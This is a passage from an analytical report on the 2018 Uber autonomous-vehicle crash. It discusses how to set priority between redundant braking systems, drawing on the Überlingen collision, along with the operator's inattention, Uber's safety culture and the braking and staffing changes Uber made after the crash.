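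Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, listed contradictory rules among the causes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). One crew's manual gave the controller priority, while the other crew had clear instructions to follow the onboard collision-avoidance system. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed their onboard systems. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave those systems priority over controllers.

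The Überlingen collision shows why it should be decided in advance which system has priority, but it does little to justify switching off the second system. The onboard collision-avoidance system acts only when the usual separation between aircraft has failed, so waiting for the air traffic controller to confirm its advice would defeat its purpose. Emergency braking in a car has a similar role.

Designers can settle priority between two braking systems in several ways:

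- **Apply the stronger braking command.** Two requests to brake do not oppose each other, so this rule is simple. Either system can make up for the other's failure, as with the two branches of the Universal Robots safety system, but a false alarm in either one also takes effect.
- **Require agreement.** *Savvy* describes a Tesla system that acted only if its camera and radar agreed. This reduces false alarms but lets one faulty sensor block the brakes. If each of two systems independently misses 10% of hazards, requiring agreement misses 19%, whereas letting either one brake misses only 1%.
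- **Decide by circumstances.** Uber and Volvo chose this after the crash. It can handle more situations, but engineers have to test many more combinations. The NTSB does not describe the rule they used.

Braking can conflict with steering because both use the same tyre grip. If the tyres can provide 0.92 g in total, braking at 0.8 g leaves √(0.92² − 0.8²), or about 0.45 g, for steering. Uber's software was planning to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, so hard braking by a second system could have made that manoeuvre fail. The planning software needs a signal when the other system is braking, and it needs to recalculate its path in response.

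For a car like Uber's, the best default is to apply the stronger braking command and allow an exception only where tests show that steering is safer.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

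Uber had limited its software's braking and switched off City Safety, so it relied on the operator, Vasquez, to intervene. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. People are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB attributed these weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, even though the few reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The NTSB listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona had not supervised the testing sufficiently.

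Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024). Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had made these changes:

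| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First response to an emergency | No braking for one second | No suppression |
| If a collision is unavoidable | Gradual slowdown | Emergency braking |
| Jerk cap | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off while the computer drove | On |
| Tracking history after a new classification | Discarded | Kept |
| People in the car | One operator | Two, with a camera that checks the driver's attention |
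| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency so that the Volvo system could stay on. Uber could therefore have solved the interference without turning off this second layer.

Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms after it removed the suppression. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the same would hold at 45 mph. A car needs more than three times the braking distance at that speed as at 25 mph, so the software has to react to objects further away, which it is more likely to misjudge.

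Uber also ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. The new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. A steady deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², well below the old cap of 7 m/s², would then have stopped the car before it reached her. The braking caps became dangerous because the software recognized the hazard late, and a system still in development has to be able to brake hard when that happens.
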